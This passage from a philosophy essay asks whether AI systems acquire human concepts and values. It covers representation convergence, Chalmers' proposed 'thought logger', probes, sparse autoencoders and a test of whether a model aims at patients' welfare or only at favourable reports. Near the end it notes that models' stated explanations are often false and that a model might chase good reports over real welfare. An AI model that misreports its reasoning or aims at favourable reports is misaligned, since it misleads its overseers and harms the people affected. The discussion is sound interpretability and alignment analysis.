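Two systems can get a high similarity score without having the same concept. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) describes the evidence for convergence as overwhelming, but adds that a score depends on the test data as well as on the models. Suppose one system groups hospital cases by how the patients are doing and another by what the patients report. If all the reports in the test data are accurate, the two systems could agree on every case's nearest neighbours and get a perfect score, yet disagree about a sick patient who had taken a drug that makes people say they feel well.

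*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the related criticism that Huh and colleagues' hypothesis includes no adequate account of what gives a representation its content. Without one, we might mistake a spurious correlation for genuine representation. Lewis's problem arises here too, because two systems can respond alike to everything we test and still differ in what they represent.

It is also unclear what causes the convergence. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that different systems share a semantic structure but rejects the claim that they are converging on reality itself. People took the photographs and wrote the captions, and models often learn from overlapping parts of the internet, so the models might converge because they all learned from data that people made. That would weaken the evidence for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns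 learners in general. It matters less for the question of whether the systems people build acquire human categories.

### Are human values among the shared categories?

The best reason to expect language models to have concepts of what people value is that these concepts help predict what people say and do. If a model learns that Karl cares about his patients, it can better predict what he writes in his notes, what he complains about and when he stays late. Concepts like kindness, betrayal and fairness also help predict novels, court judgments and family arguments.

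We can ask whether Karl's values are a natural latent by comparing his behaviour in January with his behaviour in June. His concern for his patients might explain much of what the two months have in common, and an observer might discover it from either one. But the redundancy condition implies that a natural latent can't contain anything the behaviour doesn't determine. The ordinary and malicious interpretations of Karl predict the same behaviour after any evidence, so a natural latent of his behaviour could contain at most what they have in common, which doesn't include whether he wishes distant strangers well.

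The case against convergence is that human values depend on accidents of history. People care about status, kinship and food partly because of how they evolved, and about particular rituals because of where they grew up. A learner that studied gases would need the concept of temperature even if people had never existed, but it would have no use for the concept of honour. If learners converge on a concept only when it captures a pattern in their environment, a learner with no data about people would have no reason to acquire the concepts behind human values.

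This is a good objection to the claim that every learner would acquire concepts of human values, but not to the claim that language models do. The shapes of letters are accidents of history too, yet any system that learns to read handwriting has to distinguish them. People are a large part of a language model's environment because they wrote most of its training data.

The historical variety of values affects what such a model would learn. If its data included texts from both Utilitas and Kantopia, it would predict those texts best by learning what each community blames people for. It could do this without learning which community's views about wrongness are correct.

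The experiments on convergence give little direct evidence either way, because they mostly used pictures, videos and ordinary texts and did not test concepts of value separately. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that an image can't easily convey an idea like "I believe in the freedom of speech". If values follow the pattern that Koepke and colleagues found between vision and language, a model's category of faring well might broadly match people's but have a different boundary. It could match Karl's in thousands of ordinary recoveries and still differ for the patient who has taken the drug. That small difference could matter a great deal if the model were choosing the treatment.

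### Having a concept and being guided by it

A system could have a perfect concept of what people value and still not care about it. A swindler, for example, has to understand what his victims want. Chalmers (2025) makes the same point in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*. If we find that the concepts of killing and humans are active in a system, we don't know whether it represents killing humans as something to do or to avoid. Similarly, a system that represents banks denying loans to members of some group might believe that this often happens, or might have it as a goal.

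A model could have the concept of faring well without giving a high score to worlds in which people fare well, just as Karl and Mary could use "good" for the same property and score worlds in opposite ways.

Language agents, which are programs that use a language model to observe, remember and plan, are a useful test case. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss agents that other researchers placed in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what activities they would like and worked their answers into its plans.

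Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that, on two accounts of desire, this agent wants to hold a party. According to dispositionalists such as Stalnaker, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. According to interpretationists such as Davidson and Daniel Dennett, an agent has a desire if we can make rational sense of its behaviour by attributing that desire to it. The agent had many conversations that seem to have little in common unless we suppose that it wanted a party.

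On some theories of desire, wanting something means being disposed to feel pleasure when it seems to happen, so a system without conscious experience would want nothing. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that most theories of desire don't require consciousness.

The example also shows that an agent's concepts and goals can have different sources. The language model needed the concept of a party to make the plans, but the agent had the goal because of a sentence in its description. With a different sentence, the same model could drive an agent that tried to prevent the party. So on these accounts we should attribute the desire to the whole agent, and we could not learn what the agent wants by studying the language model alone.

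But the interpretationist argument doesn't settle whether the agent wants a party or just descriptions of one. The residents of Smallville observe their town only through written descriptions, so either desire would explain the invitations.

### Lewis's problem with computational facts

Chalmers presents his project of working out an AI system's beliefs, goals and other attitudes as a version of radical interpretation. In place of P, he starts with the computational facts about the system and any relevant facts about its environment. For a neural network, the computational facts include its structure, connection strengths, activity, inputs, outputs and history. For critics who doubt that machines have minds, Chalmers allows a broader notion of attitude, under which even a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees.

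He proposes that researchers try to build a "thought logger", a program that would list a system's attitudes as they change. For a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then an 80 per cent degree of belief that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. Nobody could keep such a log for Karl, but researchers can record almost everything that happens inside an artificial network and rerun it with different inputs. They can therefore observe many of the responses to different evidence that Elliott thinks an interpreter needs.

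Chalmers reviews several methods that researchers were using by early 2025. Most can reveal something about a system's concepts or beliefs, but little about its goals.

One method looks for the activity that makes a model give a particular answer, such as "Paris" when someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is. After researchers altered the relevant part of one model, it said the tower was in Rome and advised people to fly there to see it. This looks like a change of belief, but perhaps not of a general belief about where the tower is, because the altered model did not name the Eiffel Tower when someone mentioned a tower in Rome.

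Researchers can also train a small program, called a probe, to predict a fact from a network's activity. In one study, they used probes to read the positions of the pieces from the activity of a network that played the board game Othello. When they changed the activity so that a black piece was represented as white, the network made moves that suited the altered board. This is better evidence than a correlation alone, because it shows that the network uses the information. But the researchers could train the probes only because they already knew where the pieces were, and we have no comparable list of a system's goals.

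Sparse autoencoders break a network's activity down into many features without anyone specifying those features in advance. Researchers trained one with 34 million units on the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and just under half of the units seemed to have a recognisable meaning. When the researchers strengthened a feature connected with the Golden Gate Bridge, the model talked about the bridge obsessively. But we can't tell from a list of active concepts how they combine into a thought, or whether the thought is a belief or a goal.

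Some models also produce written reasoning, which can include explicit statements of goals. These statements come closest to the log Chalmers has in mind, but he cites evidence that models' explanations of why they reached an answer are often false. The written reasoning may also leave out important beliefs and goals.

### How could we check for a value?

To find out whether a system has the concept of faring well, we could train a probe on ordinary patients and test it on patients whose reports are false. If the probe still identified those who were faring well, this would be evidence that the system distinguishes welfare from reports. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the probe might have learned to detect the reports even if the system also represented welfare.

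To find out whether the concept guides the system, we would have to look at how the system uses the information. Suppose it recommends drug A because it represents A as the drug that helps patients. As in the Othello experiment, we could alter its activity so that it represented drug B as the one that helps, while leaving its expectations about patients' reports unchanged. If it then recommended B across many situations, this would be evidence that it aims at patients' welfare. If it changed its recommendation only when we altered what it expected patients to say, we should suspect that it aims at favourable reports.

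A language model could pass this test without caring about patients. As Chalmers notes, its original task was to predict words, and it is hard to say whether its attitudes are mainly about words or about the world. It might switch from A to B because it is trying to write what a good nurse would write in that situation. We could look for situations in which this aim and a concern for patients would lead to different answers, for example by asking the model to continue a careless nurse's notes. But even a model that cared about patients might continue them carelessly if it took them to be fiction.

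When we interpret Karl, we can rely on charity and presume that he has roughly our basic values. Chalmers concedes that the psychology of AI systems may be quite unlike ours, and he expects only that they will obey some version of the principle that an agent does what it believes will get it what it desires. Lewis's argument about swapping worlds shows that many incompatible interpretations satisfy a principle of this sort. We could narrow them down by presuming that an AI system has roughly our values too, but then we would be assuming what we set out to check.
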